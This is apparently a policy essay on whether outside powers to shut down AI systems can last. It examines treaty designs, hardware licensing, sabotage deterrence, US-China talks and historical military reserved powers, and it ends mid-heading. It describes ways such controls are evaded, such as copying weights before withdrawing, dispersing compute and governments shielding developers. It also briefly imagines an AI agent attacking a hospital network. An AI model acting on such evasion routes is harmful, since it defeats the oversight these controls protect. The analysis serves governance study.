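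None of these theories predicts that the inspectorate's side will win. They explain arrangements that survived, and defenders are easy to find for an arrangement that has lasted. Tarn gains defenders too, because every hospital that comes to rely on its model has a reason to oppose any power that might switch the model off. Tarn can also sign up new customers faster than parliament can build a backup system. So the best time to create the power, and to give other people a stake in it, is before most hospitals depend on Tarn.

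## Shutdown powers held jointly by states

A state's shutdown power would end at its border, even if no later government could repeal it. Tarn's inspectorate cannot give orders to a foreign developer or to anyone running a copy of the weights abroad, and it can affect chips that Tarn rents in another country only by pressuring Tarn.

A government that uses its shutdown power alone also puts its own developer at a disadvantage, because foreign rivals keep working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

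Under a joint power, each state could act on the machines in its own territory, and neither would fall behind the other by stopping. Tarn would also find the power harder to remove, since it would have to persuade its own government to break an agreement with a rival. But each state would have to let the other interfere with systems its hospitals and armed forces might depend on.

Governments have refused a similar bargain before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. No member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union, which had none yet, would not accept the plan.

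### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft treaty would delay such systems, possibly for decades. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty would ban training. That is about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed.
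- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without asking.

Within 120 days, governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster that small would be of little use for banned training. Inspectors would watch the declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and might rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly.

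The draft also restricts research, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling each year to about a third of the previous year's figure. Without a limit on new methods, ever smaller clusters would become dangerous. Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, so the draft relies on interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and whistleblower protection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check such limits, but leaves open which research they should ban.

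The treaty would mainly govern the making of new models, so it would hardly affect Tarn's existing model, which could go on dispatching ambulances. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people run a dangerous model would take more invasive measures, and they give this as a reason to stop before anyone trains one.

### Who could order a halt

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The council would appoint the head of a technical body to run the inspections and adjust the limits. In an emergency the head could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

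The power to halt is strongest before training begins. Suppose Tarn is American and wants to train a model using 10²³ operations. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so China could prevent it by having its inspector refuse.

Once training has started, the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. But each council member may veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not exempt pause orders. Washington could therefore apparently keep Tarn's run going over Chinese objections. Disabling chips remotely or carrying out a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site would require the council to agree by consensus. Tarn could escape all of these controls if its own government supported it, and that government is the party most likely to do so.

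China would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on the draft's "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it through computer networks, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb them. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, but a government might not feel bound by that agreement after its data centre was bombed.

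The council can also amend the treaty by consensus, without a vote of the other members, so the United States and China could together abolish the arrangement. Tarn could not do so alone, and its government could do so only by leaving the treaty.

### Other designs

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button," which would combine a registry of chips with offline licensing and built-in caps on how much work a chip may do. If an international body issued the licences, a state that ignored an order would also have to defeat the hardware. That would close the gap in MIRI's draft, where a government can protect its own developer. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls robust enough to resist states would take two to five years to develop, so their plan starts with inspectors.

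A proposal by Belfield, summarised in the same survey, includes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report a violation to the Security Council, but it cannot switch off a reactor. An AI agency with similar powers would give other governments better evidence about Tarn but could not stop it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also draws on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in arguing for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

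Few of these plans specify in any detail when the restrictions would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered withdrawal by a single state. Finke recommends restrictions for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. However, a fixed end date lets developers prepare for it, and a developer such as Tarn might spend the last year buying chips.

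### Leaving on notice

A state that has granted a power by treaty can revoke it by withdrawing. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council.

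North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993 the IAEA, acting on intelligence about undeclared plutonium, demanded a special inspection. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal that March and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its reactor site and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving almost immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

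Other governments have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate, while Scher and colleagues call North Korea a former signatory. The dispute made little practical difference. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, but they did not make it give up its programme.

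The notice period was supposed to give other states time to respond, but they had ten years' warning of a kind and still did not prevent North Korea's withdrawal. The seals made the breakout obvious but did not slow it, because the fuel and the reactor were on North Korea's own territory.

MIRI's draft copies the wording of Article X but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build a forbidden system has no reason to comply and would be more likely to expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. The clause would mainly make the violation unmistakable, giving other members clearer grounds for acting.

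A long notice period can also hurt a state with honest reasons to leave. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the leaders and starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build. Members bound by a 12-month notice period could lose their lead before they were free to respond, so Finke recommends four months. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites have longer notice periods than that.

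### No exit clause, or shared custody

A treaty can also omit the right to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or every party consents. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only in narrow cases. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

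In 1997 North Korea also tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal would require the agreement of all the other parties. North Korea remained a party and later resumed submitting reports, but few people would say that the covenant restrained it. States can stop complying with a treaty they cannot lawfully leave, and they may be less willing to join one.

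Physical arrangements can slow a state's departure from an agreement even if the law does not. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and put many of its centrifuges into storage. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The United States abandoned the deal in May 2018. Iran started exceeding the limits about a year later, and by 2022 officials estimated that it would need only weeks. The physical arrangements delayed Iran after the deal broke down, but it still had the knowledge and equipment to rebuild.

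Scher and colleagues suggest several equivalents for AI, although they left them out of the draft itself:

| Arrangement | What happens if a state leaves | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kill switches in data centres | The other state can permanently disable its chips | One side may strike first in a crisis |
| Chip licences that need several states' approval | Its chips stop as their licences run out | A partner can withhold approval during an unrelated dispute |
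| Data centres in a third country | The host can confiscate or destroy the chips | The host may be bribed, threatened or invaded |

A state that lost its chips in one of these ways would need years to replace them if it had no advanced chip factories. China would need less time, since it already makes some of its own. But a state could keep the weights, because an official could copy them onto a drive long before the government announced its departure. Shared custody is therefore better at preventing a state from training new models than at stopping it from running an old one, which takes far fewer chips.

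The dangers in the right-hand column are serious because the other state could use its power while every party is still in the agreement. If Tarn's chips needed a Chinese signature every week, China could threaten to disrupt the ambulance service in a dispute over a tariff. The states could reduce this risk by exempting chips that run hospital services, but Tarn could then hide other work on those chips.

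### Sabotage as an override without consent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describes an override that needs no treaty. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligent AI, its rivals would have good reason to disable the project. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Each country would know this and hold back from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

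The paper presents MAIM as a way to avoid conflict, not as advice to attack anyone. It argues that states already have the means and motive to threaten one another's projects, and that it is better to make those threats stable.

If Tarn's project alarmed a foreign government, that government would hold the power, its own suspicion would trigger its use, and its hackers or air force would shut the project down. Tarn's lobbyists could not get the power repealed, because no parliament had granted it. Tarn could only make its data centres harder to find or damage. But Tarn would have no court to hear its objections and no rule for restarting, and the attacker might be wrong about what Tarn was doing.

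*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. Both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a state would gain *G* if its project succeeded and lose *C* if it were sabotaged, and its rivals would detect and disable the project with probability *p*. The state should go ahead if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pC*, which means *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If the gain from success is nine times the loss from sabotage, even an 89 percent chance of being stopped will not deter the state.

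Computing power is also becoming easier to disperse. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. If a dangerous project needed 100,000 chips today and the requirement kept falling by two-thirds each year, it would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A state could also spread the work over many sites, forcing an attacker to find and hit most of them. Once the model was finished, destroying the chips that trained it would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

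The danger of escalation grows as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Without the option of quietly corrupting a training run as a low-risk warning, a government would have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war by bombing a building. The paper accepts, though, that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

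Past sabotage has more often delayed weapons programmes than ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In November 2026 President Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A delay may be more useful in AI than in weapons programmes if people use the time to make systems safer, but the sabotaged state would probably use the time to protect its next project.

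MIRI's draft treaty permits attacks much like those in MAIM, but it would define the forbidden activity in advance, so Tarn's government would know which training run might bring an attack. Under MAIM, it would have to guess how much progress its rivals would tolerate, and those rivals would have a reason to keep their real limit vague or to bluff about it.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has offered the other a right to shut down its AI systems, and no other state is publicly known to have made such an offer.

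After Xi visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

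An incident channel would help with detection. If an agent running on Tarn's model broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing could tell Washington within hours, and officials could look for the source of the attack. Washington would then decide what to do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share. The channel will therefore depend partly on domestic laws that the United States has not passed.

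Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The September statements included a promise of another round of talks in November, but it is unclear whether that round took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Each country could keep that promise without giving foreigners access to its AI systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained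 how anyone would monitor it. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

MIRI's researchers sketched six stages through which the two countries might reach the treaty. Communication channels come in the second stage, negotiated limits on training in the third, and a formal agreement in the fourth. The September channel is therefore a plausible early step, but nothing commits either side to the later ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

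Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Export controls are the closest thing to an override that one state now has over another's AI. They can slow China's developers by denying them hardware, but they cannot switch off a model that already runs on Chinese chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

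## How long armies and outgoing rulers have kept reserved powers

No outside shutdown power over AI has existed long enough for anyone to measure how long such powers last, but there is a longer record in politics. Armies and departing dictators have often handed government to elected politicians while keeping some powers for themselves, and the politicians have usually wanted those powers back. The elected government is in Tarn's position because it is subject to a power it cannot easily remove. The comparison is only about how long such powers last, since many of the political powers shielded torturers from trial, whereas Tarn's inspectorate would exist to protect the public.

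### Tutelary powers and reserved domains

The sociologist Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, distinguished two ways unelected people limit an elected government. A tutelary power is a general right to supervise the government. Its limits are vague, so the holder can object to almost any policy. A reserved domain removes particular subjects, such as the military budget, from the government's control and leaves it free to decide everything else.

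Courts and auditors can overrule governments too, but Valenzuela does not call them tutelary, because they enforce specific laws and guard against corruption and abuse. He also accepts that democracies sometimes insulate a subject from politics, as the United States does with its central bank, an arrangement that elected politicians agreed to. The reserved domains that worry him exist because somebody threatens a return to dictatorship if the government interferes with them. Linz and Stepan's *Toward Consolidated Democracies* (1996) uses the same idea to describe elected governments still constrained by "reserve domains" and military "prerogatives".

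A right to stop Tarn's model if it were found to be attacking computer networks would be narrow, like a reserved domain. A right to stop anything Tarn did that "endangered the nation" would be closer to a tutelary power. The broader right would cover dangers the drafters hadn't foreseen, but also give more people a reason to want it abolished.

Armies in four countries held powers of one or both kinds:

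| Country | Years alongside elected governments | What sustained the power | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1990–2005 | Appointed senators, allied parties and the threat of force | Amendment, after the allies stopped benefiting |
| Portugal | 1976–1982 | A pact with the parties and a temporary ban on amendments | Amendment by a two-thirds majority |
| Turkey | 1961–1980 and 1983–2003 | Force, friendly courts and secular allies | Amendment, followed by civilian control of the army |
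| Myanmar | 2011–2021 | Force and a blocking share of parliament | The army seized the rest of the government |

The dates are approximate, since some of these powers faded gradually.

### Chile

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in 1973, and his government wrote the 1980 constitution, which stated that the armed forces "guarantee the institutional order of the Republic" but did not explain how. Officers could express their views through a National Security Council, which could examine any matter that might seriously undermine the country's institutions. After changes in 1989, the heads of the army, navy, air force and police held four of the council's eight seats, and Pinochet had indirectly chosen two of the other members.

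Pinochet lost a plebiscite on his rule in 1988, and Patricio Aylwin became president in March 1990. The constitution let Pinochet remain head of the army for eight more years. He was officially subordinate to Aylwin, but Aylwin could not dismiss him. As president-elect, Aylwin had asked him to resign, and Pinochet had refused.

The armed forces also had several reserved domains. They automatically received a share of the state's copper sales, and their income, adjusted for inflation, could not fall below its 1989 level. The government had almost no say over officers' promotions or what military academies taught. A 1978 amnesty protected soldiers from prosecution for human rights abuses.

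Chile's voting rules protected these arrangements. Each district elected two members, and the leading list won both seats only if it received more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a race between two lists, slightly more than a third of the vote was enough to win half the seats. According to Valenzuela, the main right-wing alliance won 33.28 percent of the Senate vote in 1989 and 16 of the 38 elected seats (42 percent). Pinochet's government had also arranged for nine appointed senators. Their support gave the right 25 of 47 votes, enough to block any change to the constitution.

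The army mostly used its power through implied threats of force. In December 1990, Pinochet confined troops to barracks on alert while a committee of Congress was investigating army payments to his son. In May 1993, when a newspaper reported that the case had reopened, soldiers in combat dress gathered near army headquarters in the centre of Santiago. Two years later Aylwin's successor, Eduardo Frei, had the state's lawyers drop the case.

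Pinochet gave up the army command in March 1998, and British police arrested him in London that October at the request of a Spanish judge. Chilean judges began to get around the amnesty by treating disappearances as ongoing kidnappings. In 2005 Congress amended the constitution to abolish the appointed senators, let the president dismiss military commanders and reduce the National Security Council to an advisory body.

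The right voted for these changes partly because the appointed seats no longer favoured it. Frei had filled some of them in 1998, his coalition would help to fill them again in 2006, and former presidents from that coalition were entitled to seats. The other side had therefore begun to take over the body that held the power before an open amendment formally ended it. Pinochet's drafters had protected the seats well against repeal but had not ensured that their own side would keep choosing who sat in them.

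The copper money lasted longer. Congress did not vote to replace that system until 2019, fourteen years after it had ended the army's general right of supervision. This one case suggests that a narrow power over a dull subject can outlive a broad, conspicuous one, though the people who benefited from the money also wanted to keep it.

### Portugal

Portugal's officers gave up their power much more easily. They had overthrown a dictatorship in April 1974 and, after two turbulent years, agreed with the main political parties on the terms of a transition. The constitution of April 1976 set up a Council of the Revolution, made up of officers, which advised the president. The Council had a tutelary power, since it could strike down laws as unconstitutional, and a reserved domain, since it made the laws that governed the armed forces.

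The Council also intervened in non-military matters. In 1980 it blocked a centre-right government's attempts to let private companies into banking and insurance, which the constitution had reserved for the state.

The constitution protected the Council by forbidding amendments for at least five years, according to Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018). The ban was temporary, so the parties could wait for it to expire. In 1982 the governing parties and the opposition Socialists, who together had the two-thirds majority needed for an amendment, abolished the Council. A new Constitutional Court took over the job of reviewing laws, and the elected government took control of the armed forces.

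The officers did not resist. They had agreed from the start that the arrangement was transitional, and because they had ended the dictatorship, they had less to fear from prosecutors than Pinochet's officers did. The president, António Ramalho Eanes, was also a general, but he had won two elections, so he did not need the Council to stay in office.

When Portugal abolished the body that held these powers, some of the powers survived. Laws still had to pass constitutional review, but judges now carried it out. Tarn's inspectorate could end in the same way. Parliament could close it and give its right to stop the model to another independent body, so Tarn would still be subject to an outside shutdown power.

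### Turkey

Turkish officers kept their influence for about four decades, interrupted by a period of direct military rule. After a coup in 1960, the 1961 constitution created a National Security Council in which commanders gave ministers their views on security. After another coup in 1980, the 1982 constitution required the cabinet to give priority to the council's decisions. Five commanders sat on the council with the president, the prime minister and three other ministers. Until 1989 the president was Kenan Evren, the general who had led the 1980 coup.

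The 1982 constitution also gave generals immunity from prosecution and let the constitutional court ban "extreme" parties. The army could use the council to put pressure on a government it disliked, and friendly judges could ban the governing party.

In February 1997 Turkey's National Security Council presented Necmettin Erbakan, the country's first Islamist prime minister, with a list of measures that included limits on religious schooling. He signed it and resigned in June under pressure from the army and its civilian allies. The army removed his government without taking over any ministries. In January 1998 the constitutional court banned his party.

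The council began to lose its power because Turkey wanted to join the European Union, which had accepted it as a candidate in 1999 and expected civilian control of the armed forces. A constitutional amendment in 2001 gave civilians a majority on the council and made its decisions purely advisory. In 2003 parliament took executive powers away from the council's secretariat and let a civilian run it. Each change was small enough to look administrative, and the generals could not easily oppose the changes without also opposing EU membership, which most Turks wanted.

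In April 2007 Turkey's general staff, which still commanded the army, posted a warning on its website about the governing party's candidate for president. The government called an early election, the governing party won 47 percent of the vote, and its candidate became president. Over the next few years courts jailed hundreds of officers, in some cases on fabricated evidence. In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup and failed.

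Turkey's National Security Council still exists, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan chairs it and appoints the ministers and commanders who attend. Legal changes first weakened the council, and the government then took control of it. The council's continued place in the constitution therefore doesn't show that its power survived.

Removing the army's supervision did not make Turkey more democratic. Albertus and Menaldo argue in Almendron's *How flawed constitutions undermine democracy* that Erdoğan exploited public resentment of the military's privileges and then removed many other limits on his power. In 2017, voters approved 18 constitutional amendments that gave the president far more authority. Something similar happened in Hungary, where elected governments spent 20 years trying to change a constitution inherited from the communists. Viktor Orbán won the necessary two-thirds majority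 in 2010 and wrote a replacement that weakened democracy.

A badly designed shutdown power could cause similar trouble. If the inspectorate shut down harmless services so often that people came to hate it, a politician could win votes by promising to abolish it, and might abolish the reporting and testing rules along with it.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's generals had the most secure parliamentary veto of the four armies. They held a referendum on their constitution in May 2008, days after a cyclone had killed more than 100,000 people, and claimed that over 90 percent of voters had approved it. The constitution let the commander-in-chief fill a quarter of the seats in parliament and choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, which kept the army and the police outside the elected government's control.

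Changing the most important clauses required more than 75 percent of the votes in parliament. Officers held 166 of the 664 seats, and elected members held the other 498, which was exactly 75 percent. An amendment needed at least 499 votes, so even if every elected member voted for it, it would fail without the support of at least one officer.

Parliament first met under this constitution in January 2011, and the opposition led by Aung San Suu Kyi won the election of November 2015. One clause, which she could not repeal, barred her from the presidency because her children were foreign citizens. As Albertus and Menaldo describe, she chose a loyal president, and her party used its ordinary majority to create a new office from which she could direct him. She could not get around the army's own powers this way, because no new office could command soldiers who answered only to the commander-in-chief.

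In March 2020 Suu Kyi's party proposed reducing the army's share of the seats in parliament in stages, from 25 percent to 5 percent. Most members voted in favour, but the officers holding the army's seats blocked it. In November the party won more than 80 percent of the elected seats. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army arrested Suu Kyi and the president. The vice-president, whom the army had nominated, then declared a state of emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

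Myanmar's constitution allowed a transfer of power to the military in an emergency, but only the president could declare an emergency, and soldiers had just detained him. The generals therefore broke rules they had written themselves, even though no elected majority could have removed their main powers. Their reasons are still unclear. Min Aung Hlaing was due to retire within months, and an international court was hearing a case that accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya minority. He may have worried more about losing protection than about how well the voting rule secured the military's powers.

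The army itself ended the power-sharing arrangement by taking full control. Its veto had not failed in ten years, and the elected government had not repealed, evaded or captured it, but the veto did nothing to stop the army from abandoning the arrangement. This case therefore fits none of the six ways to lose a power.

### Constitutions that dictators leave behind

Albertus and Menaldo examined transitions to democracy around the world since 1800. In 80 of 122 transitions, or 66 percent, the new democracy inherited a constitution that the previous dictatorship had written. These democracies included Belgium, Sweden, Argentina, South Korea and Chile.

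The two political scientists counted a country as a democracy if voters elected its legislature and executive, more than one party existed, and control of the executive passed from one party to another. They called a constitution autocratic only if the country drafted and adopted it entirely in years of authoritarian rule. Despite the Council of the Revolution, Portugal's constitution counts as democratic because it took effect in the first year of democracy. The 66 percent figure may therefore be too low an estimate of how often old rulers or armies shaped the rules. But not every constitution written under a dictator reserves a power for anyone, so the number of tutelary powers and reserved domains could be much smaller than 80.

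Few of these democracies changed the inherited rules in ways that hurt the old elite. Between 1800 and 2006, they replaced the constitution in 26 cases, passed major amendments that reduced the elite's advantages in only 12, and never amended the text in 36. The groups overlap, since Sweden amended its constitution in 1918 and replaced it in 1974.

The 36 cases are weaker evidence of durability than they seem. In some, the constitution stayed the same because the elected government had little time to change it. Three of these are Argentine democracies that began in 1958, 1963 and 1973, and a coup ended each one within four years. Another is Liberia, which became a democracy in 2006, the last year in the data.

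Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why inherited constitutions last. Many require large majorities for amendments, and politicians who agree that a clause is bad may not agree on a replacement. A government that ignores one clause makes it easier for others to ignore the rest, including the clauses that protect the government. Officers can also use a written clause to judge when to act together, just as a clear rule can help citizens resist a government that breaks it.

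They also found that major reforms usually came after the most powerful members of the old regime had died. They argue that the survivors find it harder to organise a response. But many other things change in the meantime. Voters who remember the dictatorship grow old, and new businesses become rich without its help, so the deaths may be only part of the cause. Chile passed its main reforms in 2005, more than a year before Pinochet died but seven years after he had stopped commanding troops.

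An inspectorate can keep replacing its staff, so it would not depend on one person. But the people who remembered why parliament created it would eventually retire, and their successors might be less willing to fight for it.

### How long constitutions last

The usual estimate for the median lifespan of a constitution is 19 years. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, describes this as the predicted life of the "average" constitution, which could be mistaken for a mean. According to a description of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), only half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years. The publisher's page for the book has "nine" instead of "nineteen", which is almost certainly a misprint, because the same researchers' earlier paper gave a median of 18.

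*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions adopted in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force. The researchers counted a constitution as ended if a country suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. Their statistical method treats a constitution still in force as having lasted at least until the end of the study, so young constitutions do not count as short-lived.

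About 7 percent of constitutions died before their second birthday, and only 19 percent were still in force at the age of 50. The mean lifespan was 17 years, so close to the median that people can easily confuse the two, but they imply different risks. If half of all constitutions survive for 19 years and the yearly risk of death, *r*, never changes, then

(1 − *r*)¹⁹ = 0.5,

which gives *r* = 1 − 0.5^(1/19) ≈ 0.036, or about 3.6 percent a year. The chance of surviving ten years would be 0.5^(10/19) ≈ 0.69, or 69 percent. If 19 years were the mean instead, a constant risk would be about 5.1 percent a year, and the chance of surviving ten years would fall to 59 percent.

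The risk to a constitution changes with its age. According to a passage from the 2009 book, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the risk is highest at age fifteen and then falls steadily. The 2007 paper found two peaks, at around ten and thirty-five years, and little sign of constitutions becoming secure until almost fifty. The exact pattern is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts a middle-aged constitution can be in more danger than a new one.

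Coups and defeat in war make replacement more likely, so the risk comes in bursts, although more than half of constitutions survive even major shocks. The risk also varies by region. Jones calculates that constitutions have lasted a mean of 43 years in Western Europe and North America but only 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean, so 3.6 percent is a poor planning figure for a drafter in either Norway or Honduras.

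A constitution's design seems to greatly affect how long it lasts. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 percent chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13 percent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend, with the other measured factors held equal. Their explanation is that a leader who can change an inconvenient rule legally has less reason to throw out the whole document. Countries that find it easy to agree on amendments may also be more stable to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect.

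Easy amendment may save a constitution by letting a government remove the clause it most dislikes. Chile's 1980 constitution and Portugal's 1976 constitution are both still in force, but neither country's army kept its powers of supervision. Elkins and colleagues would record both texts as survivors, so the 69 percent figure does not estimate the chance that a shutdown power in a constitution would last ten years. It is an even weaker guide to how long one in an ordinary statute would last.

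### Why famous cases mislead

Chile, Portugal, Turkey and Myanmar are well known partly because their armies' powers lasted a long time or ended dramatically. Suppose ten countries created reserved powers. Eight quietly abolished them after three years, one kept them for thirty years, and one kept them for ten years until a coup. The average duration would be 6.4 years, but a historian who remembered only the last two cases would calculate an average of 20.

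Some reserved powers get little attention because they ended quietly. Under the agreement that ended apartheid in South Africa, the outgoing National Party was entitled to a share of government for the first five years of democracy, but it walked out in 1996, about three years early. Other powers remain on paper, but their meaning is unclear. Brazil's 1988 constitution makes the armed forces guarantors of the constitutional order, and some politicians claimed that this let the army settle disputes between the branches of government. The country's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that it did not. The clause has lasted for decades, but nobody has formally used the disputed power, so it may never have been worth much.

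Large datasets reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions, or about 1.6 percent, had lasted 100 years. But many of the 900 had been adopted less than a century earlier, so they could not yet have lasted that long. Albertus and Menaldo avoid the bias towards famous cases by starting with a full list of transitions. Their list still leaves out dictators who refused to step down because they could not get the guarantees they wanted, so the deals that appear may be the ones in which the old rulers were strong enough to protect themselves.

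### Powers with soldiers behind them

Valenzuela argued that tutelary powers and reserved domains could not last without the threat of a coup. The four cases mostly support him. Portugal's Council disappeared almost as soon as the law allowed because its officers were unwilling to fight for it. Turkey's generals lost their influence for good only after a government had defied their threat and they had not carried it out. Chile's copper money is a partial exception, because it lasted for years after a coup had stopped being a serious possibility.

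Tarn's inspectorate would have no soldiers, so it would need courts and police to enforce an order. They could deal with a company that refused to switch off a model but would be much less useful against a government that had taken Tarn's side. The periods in the table, from six years to about four decades, are therefore poor forecasts of how long an unarmed body would keep its power. An inspectorate might lose its power sooner because it could not threaten anyone who voted to abolish it. Or it might keep its power longer, because nobody would fear a coup by inspectors and most elected politicians would have no personal reason to want it gone.

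Direct control of the hardware is the closest an inspectorate could come to having its own armed force. If Tarn's chips stopped whenever the inspectors declined to renew a licence, the inspectors could enforce a shutdown without police. But the government would still pay for their office, and the police could seize the signing keys. When Aylwin asked Pinochet to resign, Pinochet had the backing of both the constitution and the army, whereas a chief inspector who received the same request would have only the statute.

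## How long outside vetoes over governments have lasted

The armies that kept reserved powers were part of the state they supervised. An AI inspectorate would stand outside Tarn, so a closer comparison is with vetoes whose holders do not belong to the government they can overrule. Five of these have records long enough to study:

| Power | Holder | Legal basis | Years in force | Last use | How it ended |
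|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing assent to a bill | British monarch | Common law and custom | Middle Ages to today | 1708 | Disuse, without repeal |
| Disallowing provincial laws | Canada's federal cabinet | Constitution Act, 1867 | 1867 to today | 1943 | Disuse, without repeal |
| Dismissing Australia's prime minister | Governor-general | Australian constitution | 1901 to today | 1975 | Still usable in law |
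| Intervening in Cuba | United States | Platt Amendment, Cuba's constitution and a treaty | 1901–1934 | 1917–1922 | A new treaty |
| Imposing laws and removing officials in Bosnia ("Bonn powers") | High Representative | Peace agreement of 1995, as foreign governments read it in 1997 | 1997 to today | July 2025 | In force, but contested |

The British monarch can be counted as an outsider because neither voters nor ministers choose the monarch, who for centuries could reject what they wanted. This is the least obvious case, since the Crown is formally part of Parliament.

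### The royal veto

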